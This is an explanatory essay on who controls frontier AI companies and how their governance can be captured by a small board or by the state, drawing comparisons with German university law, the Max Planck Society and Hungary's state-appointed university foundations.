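# Governing AI Companies Against Capture by a Small Board or by the State

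## Who controls an AI company, and what capture means

The governance of an AI company is the set of rules that determine who makes its decisions and who can appoint or replace those people. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems, and whoever controls one of these companies decides what it builds, when it releases a system and who may use it. That power could end up with a government, or with a founder or a few directors whom nobody else can check. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted unusual structures meant to stop investors from having the final say. Universities have a much longer history of letting researchers run their own affairs while the state pays many of the bills. Legal scholars disagree about how well such arrangements work inside a company, and few of the arrangements have been seriously tested.

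### How a company works by default

A company's basic rules come from the law of the place where it registers, which for most large American companies is Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's subchapter *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do. Shareholders elect the directors for one year at a time unless the company has staggered their terms, as Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, explained in *Roven v. Cotter*. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove a director early without giving a reason, though they normally need one if terms are staggered.

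The board, in turn, chooses the chief executive. Shareholders cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves, however many shares they own, unless the company's charter (its founding document) allows it. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Gorman v. Salamone*, describes a court ruling that treated removing an officer as a business decision, which belongs to the board. An owner who wants a new chief executive therefore has to persuade the directors or replace them first.

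Young technology companies follow the same pattern with different owners. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes their usual bargain with venture capital funds, which invest in risky startups. The funds ask for board seats and preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. Together, the funds often hold most of the votes. Through the board, they can hire and dismiss senior managers, approve the budget and influence whether to sell the company.

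A charter can change much of this, mainly through share classes, which are types of share with their own voting and economic rights. Delaware allows a charter to reserve the election of certain directors to one class, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Founders use share classes to keep control after they have sold most of the company. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that founders hold 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind, with less than 20% of the economic value, because their shares carry ten votes each. At both companies' 2026 annual meetings, a majority of the other shareholders backed a proposal for one vote per share, but the proposals failed, with 26.5% of the votes at Meta and 31.2% at Alphabet.

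Elon Musk's position at SpaceX, which acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026, is stronger still. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, Musk's class of shares elects a majority of the board. Other shareholders who want to put a proposal to a vote must own 3% of the voting shares, have held them for six months and canvass holders of 67% of the voting power. Only Musk's class can remove him from the board or from his posts as chairman and chief executive. Fortune (2026) quotes a critical letter from investors pointing out that he can be removed only with his own vote.

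A mission guardian is a body without a profit interest that can appoint or remove a company's directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elects directors through a special class of shares, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

### Whose interests the directors serve

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the interest of those they serve, who in an ordinary company are the shareholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that because most investors own shares across the whole market, directors who serve them should avoid profits that damage the wider economy. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders only as investors in that particular company.

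The opinion also explains negative externalities, which are costs that fall on third parties. Unless a law stops them, the owners of a factory that switches to a cheaper and dirtier process keep all the extra profit, while the harm from the pollution spreads across the neighbourhood. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) treats AI safety as the same problem on a huge scale, because a company that releases a dangerous system earns the revenue while everyone shares the danger.

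The duty to shareholders does not require directors to take every profitable risk. Courts rarely second-guess an honest business judgment, and a board can usually argue that caution protects the company's long-term value. But Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits shareholders financially. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) adds that managers can in practice get away with giving up profit for the public good if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. An AI company that shelved its best model for a year would be making a much larger and more visible sacrifice.

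### The public benefit corporation and its weak enforcement

In 2013, Delaware created the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may sacrifice some profit for other goals. They must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations.

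Few people can enforce this wording, though it sounds demanding. Under the Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe outsiders no duty on account of the public benefit, so neither a member of the public nor a researcher at an AI company can sue on the ground that the company has betrayed its purpose. Only shareholders can, and only if they own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, that is a $10 billion stake. Once a company lists on a national stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough, an amount employees could reach by pooling their holdings. The company must also send shareholders a report on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that.

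Shareholders who qualify to sue face a second obstacle, because the law treats directors as having met their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself make a director interested, so a director whose shares would gain value from an early release can still meet this standard.

A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing*, a case about the student lender MPower Financing. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) reports that the company needed money and two existing investors offered a loan convertible into shares. Conversion would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Shareholders sued the committee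 of directors that had negotiated the deal, arguing in essence that it had not tested the market for a better one. The court dismissed the case. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best value for shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and its stated public benefit. The statute protected the committee because it was well informed and had no conflict of interest. The court also suggested that the committee's process would have passed a stricter test, so the case is not evidence of abuse.

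The public benefit corporation form protects both directors who put the mission ahead of profit and directors who do the opposite, provided they deliberate properly. McDonnell and Rozenshtein concluded in 2024 that the form would do little to stop a company from treating its public purpose as a pretext. The *Drakes Landing* ruling gives little reason to revise that conclusion. Real constraint has to come from a stricter charter, a mission guardian, or a state attorney general with authority over a nonprofit parent, as at OpenAI.

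### Board capture and state capture

Board capture occurs when a small group on or behind a company's board gains control that others in the structure can no longer correct. At a hypothetical AI company called Northlight, a trust of five people elects most of the board, and the trustees choose their own successors. Each time a trustee retires, the chief executive recommends a friend, and the others agree. After six years, the chief executive's friends hold three of the five seats. Safety staff then report that a new model is unfit for release, and the board releases it. No one has broken a rule, the trustees decline to replace any director, the shareholders have no vote on those seats, and no court will hear the staff.

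A board is captured when no one can correct the people in charge. A bad decision alone is not capture, and neither is a powerful chief executive whom the board could still dismiss. A founder with a permanent majority of the votes has legally captured the board from the start. Investors in SpaceX can read the terms before they buy, but people affected by its AI systems have not agreed to them.

Political scientists usually use "state capture" to mean that private interests gain control of a government. Here it means that a government gains control of an AI company's decisions by means other than general law. Suppose a ministry is the largest customer of Northlight, an AI company. An official tells the chief executive that the ministry will end its contracts unless the company appoints the ministry's candidate as head of research and drops a study of failures in the ministry's own systems.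 No statute gives the ministry authority over either decision, no competitor receives the same demand, and there is no written order for a court to review.

Ordinary regulation differs from the official's demand, even when it is severe. If a legislature required every developer above a certain size to pass a safety test before releasing a model, Northlight might lose more money and freedom than it would by giving in to the official. The rule would still be general law, because it would come from elected representatives and apply to everyone in the same position, and the company could challenge it in an independent court. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss going further, with a federal charter that every AI developer would need and that a regulator could revoke. Such a system could also be lawful regulation, though it would give officials a power they might misuse. A statute aimed at a single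 institution is harder to classify, because it is a law but not a general one. A government's refusal to buy is also hard to classify. Any customer may take its business elsewhere, but a government can also use the threat of doing so to gain control over decisions unrelated to the purchase.

Nobody elected the directors of an AI company, their decisions affect whole populations, and a democracy should not need a private firm's permission to protect itself. These are serious reasons to want strong public oversight and to distrust a company that presents its own independence as a public good. Some people would go further and reject the worry about state capture altogether. But that argument depends on voters acting through law, so it lends little support to an official who uses private pressure to avoid a vote or a court. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, who call the state the ultimate body charged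 with protecting the public, also warn that governments in an AI arms race could become "the most dangerous actors of all".

### Why protection against one invites the other

The obvious defence against a government or impatient investors is to let a body choose its own members and to stop anyone else from removing them. Lawyers call this a self-perpetuating body. Fried and Reiter describe its members as agents without principals, because they have power over others' property but answer only to themselves.

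The main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies created a board controlled by independent directors, who picked their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about two decades the directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever went around the directors and gave the distributor what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel indefinitely, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

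The case is a narrow warning. Fried and Reiter count only one other company, OpenAI, with guardians as fully insulated as these. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they analyse. Unilever eventually corrected the directors, at great expense, so the board capture was not complete. Evidence from Europe is more favourable. Foundations with self-perpetuating boards own ordinary businesses in Denmark and elsewhere, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these businesses mostly perform as well as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk. McDonnell and Rozenshtein concede, though, that such boards are hard to hold to account if they turn to self-dealing or misread their mission.

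Giving outsiders power over a company's guardian body makes capture by its own members less likely but creates another danger. An override, which lets shareholders or others dissolve the guardian without its consent, gives investors back the final say. Fried and Reiter expect Anthropic's override to deter its trustees from "doing too much", but accept that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. Government-appointed directors would answer to the public. McDonnell and Rozenshtein favour one or a few such seats, enough to give regulators information and a voice, but oppose a majority. Even so, a government that can fill two seats might press for a third, and a weak legislature or a frightened company might allow it.

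### Five questions for any structure

How exposed an institution is to either kind of capture depends on the answers to five questions, which apply to universities as well as companies.

The power to choose an AI company's decision-makers may lie with shareholders, a founder, a ministry, the staff or the sitting decision-makers themselves. Formal rights don't always show who has this power. At Northlight, the trustees voted, but the chief executive supplied the candidates' names.

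*Who can remove office-holders, and on what grounds?* Removal protection, a rule that an office-holder can be dismissed only for stated causes, shields an honest trustee from a hostile government but also makes a corrupt one harder for anyone to remove.

A company's funders can undo its charter. Fan and Nguyen describe how, when a startup falls short of its plans, new investors may come in and install their own board, while earlier investors may lose their privileges and part of their stake. A state that is a company's main funder or customer has the same kind of leverage, even if it owns no shares.

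Researchers can resign and take their skills to a competitor. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do so, which helped reverse the dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Researchers cannot take the company's models or computing power with them, so their threat is strongest when another firm is ready to supply both.

Delaware law mostly protects directors who have followed a proper procedure. People with enough votes can amend a mission written into a company's charter. A constitutional right is much harder to remove, but it protects people only to the extent that courts enforce it.

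## German universities and the Max Planck Society: self-governance protected by the constitution

For more than fifty years, German researchers have used a constitutional right to defend their say in running their institutions. The German states fund most universities and write the laws that organise them. The federal government and the states jointly fund the Max Planck Society, which runs research institutes outside the universities. Scientists in both systems have legal powers over appointments that a minister or manager cannot simply ignore. But an earlier German guarantee of academic freedom did not protect Jewish scientists in 1933.

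### Article 5(3) and whom it protects

Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949, begins: "Arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free." If a ministry orders a researcher to drop a study, the researcher can challenge the order in court under this provision. But a government that pays for the laboratories rarely needs to forbid anything, because it can choose the people who run them or write the rules for choosing them.

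The Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down laws that conflict with the Basic Law, therefore held in its 1973 university judgment that Article 5(3) also requires the state to organise the research it funds so that academics stay free to work independently, as far as the institution's other tasks allow. Individual researchers can demand such arrangements when their freedom depends on them. *The Struggle for Codetermination and the Group University*, published by German History in Documents and Images, gives the judgment's official summary in English.

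Universities hold the right too, as the constitutional lawyer Christoph Möllers explains in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *University Autonomy*. A state may found a university and decide its basic character, but academics must then organise and run it. Humboldt University won a case on this ground in June 2025. According to osna.fm's *Court Blocks Berlin University Law*, Berlin had required universities to offer permanent contracts to researchers who completed a qualification phase on a fixed-term contract. The court held that the requirement infringed academic freedom and that Berlin had no power to legislate on the matter.

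Möllers also points out that Article 5(3) does not guarantee universities steady funding or reliably protect them from closure, and that politicians can threaten budget cuts to discourage research they dislike. In a 2015 ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the state of Brandenburg could abolish the university at Cottbus by statute and merge it with another institution. The court rejected the departments' complaint because Article 5(3) gave them no special right to take part in the reorganisation. It partly upheld the professors' complaint because the law had put a provisional leadership in charge of the new university with no self-governing body to control it.

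Private money can threaten research as well. In a legal opinion, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, argues that a state university may not let funders with an interest in the results control its appointments, research priorities or publications. This is a legal argument, not a court ruling, but it follows from the idea that the state must organise universities so that research stays free.

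### The 1973 judgment: who votes, and with what weight

Until the 1960s, professors largely governed German universities. In 1971 Lower Saxony introduced the "group university", which gave research associates, students and non-academic staff equal representation with the professors on governing bodies. Professors filed a constitutional complaint.

The court held that professors had no constitutional right to their old monopoly, because the Basic Law does not prescribe any particular form of university and a group university is compatible with academic freedom. Students and junior researchers could therefore keep their votes. But when a mixed body decides matters that directly affect research or teaching, the voting rules must reflect the professors' special position.

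Professors must have half of the votes on teaching, and more than half on research and on the appointment of new professors. In a council of 20 members, ten professors could block a new degree programme but would need one more vote to approve it, while eleven could appoint a colleague even if everyone else voted against it. The English translation of the summary has "more than half" for teaching too, but the German original, in *Der Streit um Mitbestimmung und Gruppenuniversität* (German History in Documents and Images), requires only half.

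The court also required clear criteria separating professors from the other groups, which makes it harder for a government to dilute the professors' vote by reclassifying other staff as professors. It also barred non-academic staff from voting on research and teaching on the same terms as everyone else. In practice, universities have gone beyond the court's minimum. *Konstante im Wandel* (Geis, 2023) reports that professors must now form the majority in senates and faculty councils on both teaching and research matters.

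Meinel's *Das erste Hochschulurteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom Mai 1973* (2017) counts the judgment among the most disputed in the court's history. The dissenting judges objected that outstanding scholars are not necessarily good at running a university, and that in free science the better argument should win, without a rule that puts everyone but the professors in a permanent minority. In the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's collection of responses, *BVerfG Urteil zur Mitbestimmung an den Hochschulen der BRD*, the education union GEW accused the court of turning academic freedom into a right to rule. The majority argued that professors hold the key position in academic life. That is a good reason to protect them from a ministry or a coalition of non-researchers, but a weaker reason to give them the final say over junior researchers, who also do research and whom Article 5(3) also protects.

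The judgment did not require professors to hold a majority in the assembly that elected the university's rector or president. The court reasoned that choosing a leader affects research only indirectly. That reasoning became harder to defend once the leaders gained real power.

### The Hannover decision: more power for managers, more say for academics

From the late 1990s, several states moved decisions from ministries and academic senates to presidents, deans and small executive boards. The Federal Constitutional Court (2004) accepted this in a case from Brandenburg, holding that a law may give decisions to a single manager if it limits the manager's powers and if the organisation as a whole poses no "structural threat to academic freedom". The court added that parliament is better placed to design universities than academics, who have interests of their own. In a later case from Hamburg,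 a law professor complained that successive amendments had weakened the faculty council in favour of the dean's office. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) responded that the more power a law gives to managers, the stronger the elected bodies' rights to information, participation and control must be.

The court explained what this means for appointing and removing managers in a case about Hannover Medical School, a public university with its own hospital. A professor on its academic senate, the elected body that represents the university's members, challenged a law that had shifted most decisions to a three-person executive board. A state ministry appointed the board for terms of up to six years. The board decided the school's structure and budget, and the senate could only give an opinion on most of these decisions.

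The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) ruled largely in the professor's favour. It held that the more academic decisions a law transfers from the academics' representative body to managers, the more that body must take part in appointing and removing the managers and in their decisions. It defined academic decisions broadly to include budgets and organisational plans, because the freedom to do research depends on money and laboratories. At a medical school, they also include decisions on patient care that researchers cannot separate from their work.

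The court then examined each seat on the board, with different results.

| Board member | The senate's role under the law | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Research and teaching (also the president) | Alone proposes the candidate; can propose removal with a three-quarters majority and good cause | Right to propose is sound; hurdle for removal is too high; senate needs more influence over the search for candidates |
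| Finance and administration | Can comment on appointment and removal | Too weak, because budgets determine what research is possible |
| Patient care | Can comment on appointment and removal | Acceptable, but the senate must have some part in the search for candidates |

The court objected that the academics did not have enough votes to remove a president on their own. In a senate of 20 members, 14 of them academics, even a unanimous academic vote would fall one short of the 15 needed. The law also required good cause, so a president could lose the academics' confidence entirely and still keep the post. The court accepted that office-holders deserve some protection, but held that with a threshold this high, a vote that reaches it is itself good cause, because it shows that the academics no longer trust the person.

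The ruling also limits the ministry, which may reject the senate's candidate for the research seat only for solid legal reasons backed by an important public interest, not because it would prefer someone else. The court was equally concerned about managers and ministry acting together. The senate was formally entitled to decide the main points of the school's development plan, but the school had made no such plan since 2005. The board had instead settled the basic questions in agreements with the ministry, on which the senate could only comment. The court required the state to ensure that the senate could use its planning power, if necessary by going to court to make the board do the preparatory work.

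One professor could bring this case without waiting for a harmful decision, because the court treats a badly designed organisation as an infringement in itself. A researcher at a Delaware public benefit corporation has no comparable right. At the imaginary company Northlight, a Hannover-style rule would give researchers a say in choosing the trustees and a workable way to remove them. The more power the trustees had, the stronger the researchers' role in both would have to be.

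The rule is the closest German law comes to a safeguard against a small board, but it is slow and vague. The case dates from 2007, and the court left the old provisions in force until the legislature replaced them, with a deadline at the end of 2015. The sliding scale also doesn't tell a legislature how many votes or vetoes are enough. In 2016 the constitutional court of the state of Baden-Württemberg was more specific. It held that professors must be able to block a university leader's election, and that they must be able to remove a leader who has lost their confidence without needing the consent of other groups, another body or the state. This is clearer, but it makes the leader depend on a single group, which raises the question of who would correct the professors.

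### How the Max Planck Society governs itself

The Max Planck Society answers that question differently, by mixing scientists with outsiders and giving the scientists a veto over the most important decisions. It is a private association, although governments provide most of its funding. Balcar and Renn, in *Das Ringen um die Steuerbarkeit der MPG*, a history of the Society's governance, explain that this legal form gives the Society constitutional freedom of association as well as the protection of Article 5(3). They trace its independence from both state and industry to the British and American occupation authorities, who insisted on it after the Nazi period.

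Under the Max Planck Society's *Satzung der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2020), its statutes, the main bodies are:

- The General Meeting of all members, who have one vote each. The members include the scientific members, who are mostly institute directors, and the individuals and companies that support the Society with donations. The meeting elects up to 32 senators for six-year terms and can amend the statutes by a two-thirds majority.
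- The senate, which also includes the chairs of the scientists' own bodies, three elected staff researchers, the head of the works council (which represents employees) and up to five government ministers. It sets the budget, opens and closes institutes and appoints their directors.
- The president, whom the senate elects by a two-thirds majority in a secret ballot for six years, with one further term possible. Removing the president also takes two-thirds of the senate.
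- The Scientific Council, in which the scientific members and one elected staff researcher from each institute sit in three sections according to subject.

The Max Planck Society's scientists do not control its senate. The *Übersicht über die Zusammensetzung des Senats der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2026) lists 45 members, excluding honorary ones. Sixteen are directors or researchers at the Society's institutes, five are serving members of the federal or state governments, and eight are current or former business leaders. The rest include a trade union leader, the president of Germany's highest civil and criminal court and two journalists. Balcar and Renn report that the first senate, in 1948, had twelve members, nearly all scientists, but that by 1971 only 11 of its 39 members were scientists, while 17 came from business and eight from politics. Hans Zacher, a former president of the Society,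 defended the presence of outsiders, arguing that they gave it legitimacy with the public and made it easier to push through unpopular decisions such as closures.

The scientists' main power lies in the sections, because the senate cannot appoint or remove an institute director against the relevant section's objection. Section members who work at the institute concerned cannot vote on the section's recommendation, so a director's closest colleagues cannot decide the matter. If a government persuaded the senate to dismiss a director whose findings had embarrassed the government, scientists from other institutes could stop the dismissal.

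The Society also chooses people before topics, a practice called the Harnack principle after Adolf von Harnack, the first president of the Society's predecessor. It looks for an outstanding scientist and builds an institute or department around that person, rather than advertising for someone to carry out a set programme. The Max Planck Society (2019) describes its directors as free to determine their own long-term research, and under the statutes they choose which projects to pursue and in what order. When a director retires, the Society can close the department or change its field. Balcar and Renn credit much of the Society's flexibility to this, since it has no courses to teach and need not continue an exhausted line of research.

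Public money pays for nearly all of the Max Planck Society's work. The Society's *Jahresabschluss*, its annual accounts, records €2.21 billion in institutional grants for 2025 and another €344 million for individual projects. Under a long-standing agreement, the federal government and the states in principle each pay half of the basic grant, though the federal share is much larger for the Society's plasma physics institute. The Society receives most of this money as a block grant and divides it among the institutes itself, so a minister who dislikes one study cannot simply remove it from the budget. Because the federal government and sixteen states, governed by different parties, share the funding, it is also harder for any one government to use money as a threat.

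The threat still affects the Society's behaviour. Balcar and Renn describe leaders who feared that any problem, such as a critical report from public auditors, could give politicians a reason to question the Society's autonomy. From the 1980s, the Society grew less willing to change its statutes, partly to avoid giving the governments an opening. This caution has helped preserve its independence, but it has also kept the Society from reforming itself.

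### What the Kaiser Wilhelm Society did in 1933

The Max Planck Society's predecessor, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, faced a much harder test. Like its successor, it was a private association that built institutes around eminent scientists, and it depended less on public money. The German constitution of 1919 also declared science and its teaching free.

On 7 April 1933, Hitler's cabinet issued a law that expelled Jews and political opponents from the civil service, with exceptions for front-line veterans and some others. Two weeks earlier, parliament had given the cabinet the power to make laws without parliament's approval, even laws that broke the constitution. The government applied the civil service law to the Society's institutes that were funded mainly with public money, and the Society's leaders carried out the dismissals.

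Its president, the physicist Max Planck, sought exemptions for a few eminent scientists and raised the matter with Hitler in May, without success. When the chemist Otto Hahn suggested that leading professors protest together, Planck advised against it because he expected many others to claim the protesters' posts.

Fritz Haber, who directed the institute for physical chemistry, resigned rather than dismiss his Jewish staff. He was of Jewish descent himself, but his war service exempted him from dismissal. He left Germany and died in January 1934. The authorities put a Nazi loyalist in charge of his institute and turned it to military research. A year after Haber's death, the Society showed some courage by holding a memorial for him although the education ministry had forbidden university staff to attend. But by 1945 it had driven out about a hundred researchers.

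The government did not have to seize the Society, because the Society's leaders obeyed its order. The law applied to the whole civil service, not just the Society. But parliament did not pass it, it targeted people for their descent, and no independent court could overturn it. A rule that applies to everyone is not lawful oversight if nobody can vote on it or challenge it. Haber's resignation hardly hurt the state, which kept his laboratory and could easily replace him.

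Defenders of today's model can fairly reply that its legal setting is very different. Germany has had a constitutional court since 1951, and it has repeatedly struck down university laws. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *University Autonomy for the Common Good*, the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, also protects academic freedom, and the EU's Court of Justice has applied it against Hungary. The Society's rules have also changed. Balcar and Renn note that its predecessor's senate had included representatives of the Nazi party, the state and industry, none of whom got a seat in 1948.

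Today, these protections would probably stop a minister from dismissing scientists for their descent. They would be much weaker against a government that had already captured the courts. The Society's president warned in *Choosing Academic Freedom* (Cramer, 2026) that political interference in science is growing within Europe too.

### Objections to rule by scientists

Some critics ask why scientists should have so much control over public money. Voters pay for the research and have a legitimate interest in what it achieves. German law partly accepts this. The legislature decides how universities work, within the limits the court has set, and the Max Planck Society gives ministers seats and accepts public audits. Article 5(3) rests on the idea, which the court repeated in the Hannover decision, that research serves society best when nobody requires it to be useful or politically convenient.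 This argument for self-governance is stronger for basic research than for hospital management, and the court gave academics less say over the Hannover board's patient care seat.

Self-governing scientists may also go easy on one another. Critics of German universities have long complained that professors on committees avoid interfering with each other's budgets. Balcar and Renn find a related weakness in the Max Planck Society, whose structure protected it well from outside pressure but sometimes also kept out new ideas. As a remedy, the Society relies on boards of external scientists, which it says regularly evaluate every institute and draw more than three-quarters of their members from research institutions abroad. These boards can expose poor work, but the Society decides whether to act on it.

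The most serious objection is that directors have too much power over the people who work under them. Under the statutes, a director appoints and dismisses the institute's other researchers, decides how to spend its budget and sets its research programme. A doctoral student or a researcher on a short contract may therefore depend on one person for a salary, a topic and a reference. Balcar and Renn trace the directors' double role, as leading scientists and as heads of their institutes, to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society. They argue that the Max Planck Society adopted this tradition largely without question and that it later obstructed reform. The section veto that protects a director from a hostile minister also makes it harder to remove a director who treats staff badly, because other directors hold most of the votes in a section.

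The statutes give staff some protection. A researcher who opposes a director's decision on an important scientific matter can take it to the section, and can attach a dissenting opinion to the institute's annual report. If mediation fails in a dispute, either side can ask the president to set up a commission. Unless the two sides have agreed on another solution, the Society's bodies must bring the case back to the commission before departing from its recommendations. Directors generally hold their management role for a limited period, though they keep the right to do independent research if the senate does not renew it. Staff researchers have three seats in the senate.

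These safeguards are useful but modest. Each institute sends one staff researcher to its section, usually for a single three-year term, and that person will often still be working under the director. Researchers can appeal to the section over scientific disagreements, but one whose contract runs out has little to appeal against. The same tension exists in the universities, where Humboldt University used academic freedom in 2025 to defeat a Berlin law meant to give junior researchers more security. A university can reasonably insist on choosing whom it employs permanently, but the ruling leaves junior researchers more dependent on the people who decide whether to keep them.

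## Hungary and the United States: how governments gained control over universities

A German professor can ask the constitutional court to strike down a law that gives managers too much power over research. Academics in Hungary and the United States have had weaker protection, and in recent years governments in both countries have gained control over decisions that universities used to make themselves. Hungary's government chose the boards that ran 21 universities, and Florida's governor changed the majority on the board of a small public college. When the US federal government stopped research grants to Columbia and Harvard and demanded changes to how they were run, Columbia settled and Harvard went to court.

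### Hungary: trustees for life

In 2021, Hungary's parliament, where Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's alliance held two-thirds of the seats, passed a law on foundations that manage public assets for a public purpose. The government then moved most state universities into such foundations. It explained in a court submission, *Statement in intervention submitted by Hungary* (2024), that the state had handed over the buildings along with its rights as founder and owner.

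The founder's rights mattered most, because they included the power to appoint trustees. The higher education minister used that power to choose each foundation's first board. The government asked rectors and the presidents of two national academies to suggest names, and says it considered them. From then on, the state had no formal say. The trustees and the foundation's supervisory board together filled vacancies on the board of trustees, which made each foundation self-perpetuating.

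Trustees also held their seats for life, according to Népszava's *Itt a vége, az MCC mellett két hét múlva felszámolják Áder, Schmidt* (2026). Népszava, a left-leaning daily, describes the typical trustee as a politician or a business figure with political ties. If the minister appointed a 50-year-old in 2021 who served until the age of 80, that trustee would stay through eight parliamentary elections. In Metropol's *Hankó Balázs* (2026), Balázs Hankó, the minister responsible for universities until the 2026 election, said that politicians had made up 13% of the trustees before they all resigned, compared with half in Austria. But his count leaves out allies who held no political office, and the resignations did not remove the other trustees the government had chosen.

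The university senates lost much of their power to the boards. This happened at Budapest's University of Theatre and Film Arts in 2020, a year before the general law. A new board chosen by the government took over decisions on the budget, organisation and staffing from the senate. The university's leaders resigned, and students occupied the building for more than two months.

At least one senate kept some power. *Presentation of Prof. Béla Merkely* (2025), given to an EU court by the rector of Semmelweis University, Hungary's leading medical school, states that his senate re-elected him in January 2023 by 36 votes to 8, with a second candidate on the ballot. Staff and researchers who elect their rector have real influence. But the German court's reasoning in the Hannover case applies here too, since whoever controls the budget decides what research is possible.

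The Hungarian government argued that a foundation under private law is independent of whoever is in office, can pay academics according to performance and can respond faster to the market. These are reasons for a university to leave the civil service, but not for a minister to pick trustees who then serve for life. Parliament could have given the same freedom over pay to boards with fixed terms and some members elected by university senates.

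### The EU's funding ban

In December 2022, the Council of the European Union, where member states' ministers vote, barred the European Commission from making new funding commitments to the foundations or the universities they ran. The universities could finish existing projects but could not win new grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, or from Erasmus+, which pays for student exchanges.

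The Council gave its reasons in *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (2022). The Commission had found that Hungary did not apply its rules on public procurement and conflicts of interest to the foundations, and that the foundations were not transparent about how they handled money. Hungary extended both sets of rules to them in October 2022, but senior politicians could still sit on the boards, and from 1 November Hungary once again let them take paid posts there. A politician could therefore help set the government's policy on universities while sitting on a board that was applying for EU money. The ban was based on a 2020 regulation that protects the EU's budget from breaches of the rule of law, not on academic freedom.

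Six universities sued, and Hungary supported them, arguing that the EU had not shown any misuse of its money and had not looked at any university individually. The universities lost their grants permanently because other applicants received the money. Hankó put the number of excluded students at 240,000.

The EU's General Court dismissed all six cases on 30 September 2026. Portfolio's *Lesöpörte az Európai Unió Törvényszéke az Erasmus-ügyben a magyar felperesek érvelését* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The court held that the EU may act against a badly designed system before anyone abuses it, which is close to the German view that a badly designed organisation is a violation in itself. It found that the boards had enough influence over budgets, operations and organisation to create a real danger that politics would affect research projects, appointments and even the choice of students for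 exchanges. The court also found the ban proportionate, because it applied only to new commitments and did not cover other Hungarian universities. The weakness of the remedy is that it harmed researchers and students, who had not chosen the boards.

Despite the ban, the foundations kept their self-perpetuating boards until Orbán lost power. Hungary passed a further law on trustees' conflicts of interest in late 2024, but the Commission judged it insufficient (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*).

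### After the 2026 election

Péter Magyar's party won the 2026 election, and his government agreed with the European Commission in May to phase out the foundations, one of many conditions for releasing frozen EU money. Parliament then amended the constitution and the related laws. According to Origo's *Nagy változások jönnek a közérdekű vagyonkezelő alapítványok működésében* (2026), the university foundations will close on 1 August 2027, and the senates will regain the decision-making powers they had lost. The government also pointed to the money involved. By 2024, foundations of this type, including those that ran no university, had received more than 3,000 billion forints of public assets, roughly €8 billion.

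The new government has used the same power of appointment to undo the old arrangement. The education site Eduline reported in *Lannert Judithoz kerültek az egyetemeket fenntartó kekvák alapítói jogai* (Palotás, 2026) that the education minister, Judit Lannert, now holds the founder's rights over the university foundations. Her ministry invited applications for board seats and consults the senates, but makes the final choice itself. Népszava considers this important because many universities' leaders benefited from the Orbán system and may not want to expose what went wrong.

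Unlike in 2021, the ministry recruits openly, and the new trustees' terms end when the foundations close. But the universities will then return to the state, and a later government could exert control over them without first creating a foundation. Their protection will depend on which powers the senates regain and how easily a future parliament can remove those powers.

On 23 September 2026, the Commission proposed reopening EU programmes, citing Hungary's progress on procurement, corruption and conflicts of interest, as Eunews' *Hungary* (2026) reports. The Council agreed on 13 October, ending a ban that had lasted almost four years.

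### Chalmers: when a foundation does help

Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg is also owned by a foundation, whereas most Swedish universities are state agencies. Its president regards foundation ownership as a source of freedom. In *How free should a university really be?* (Nilsson Jacobi, 2025), he argues that state agencies control much Swedish research by funding individual projects, so people outside the universities decide what is relevant. Chalmers controls its own capital, and he hopes the returns will let its researchers follow their curiosity more often, though he presents this as a long-term aim. He also has an obvious interest in praising the model.

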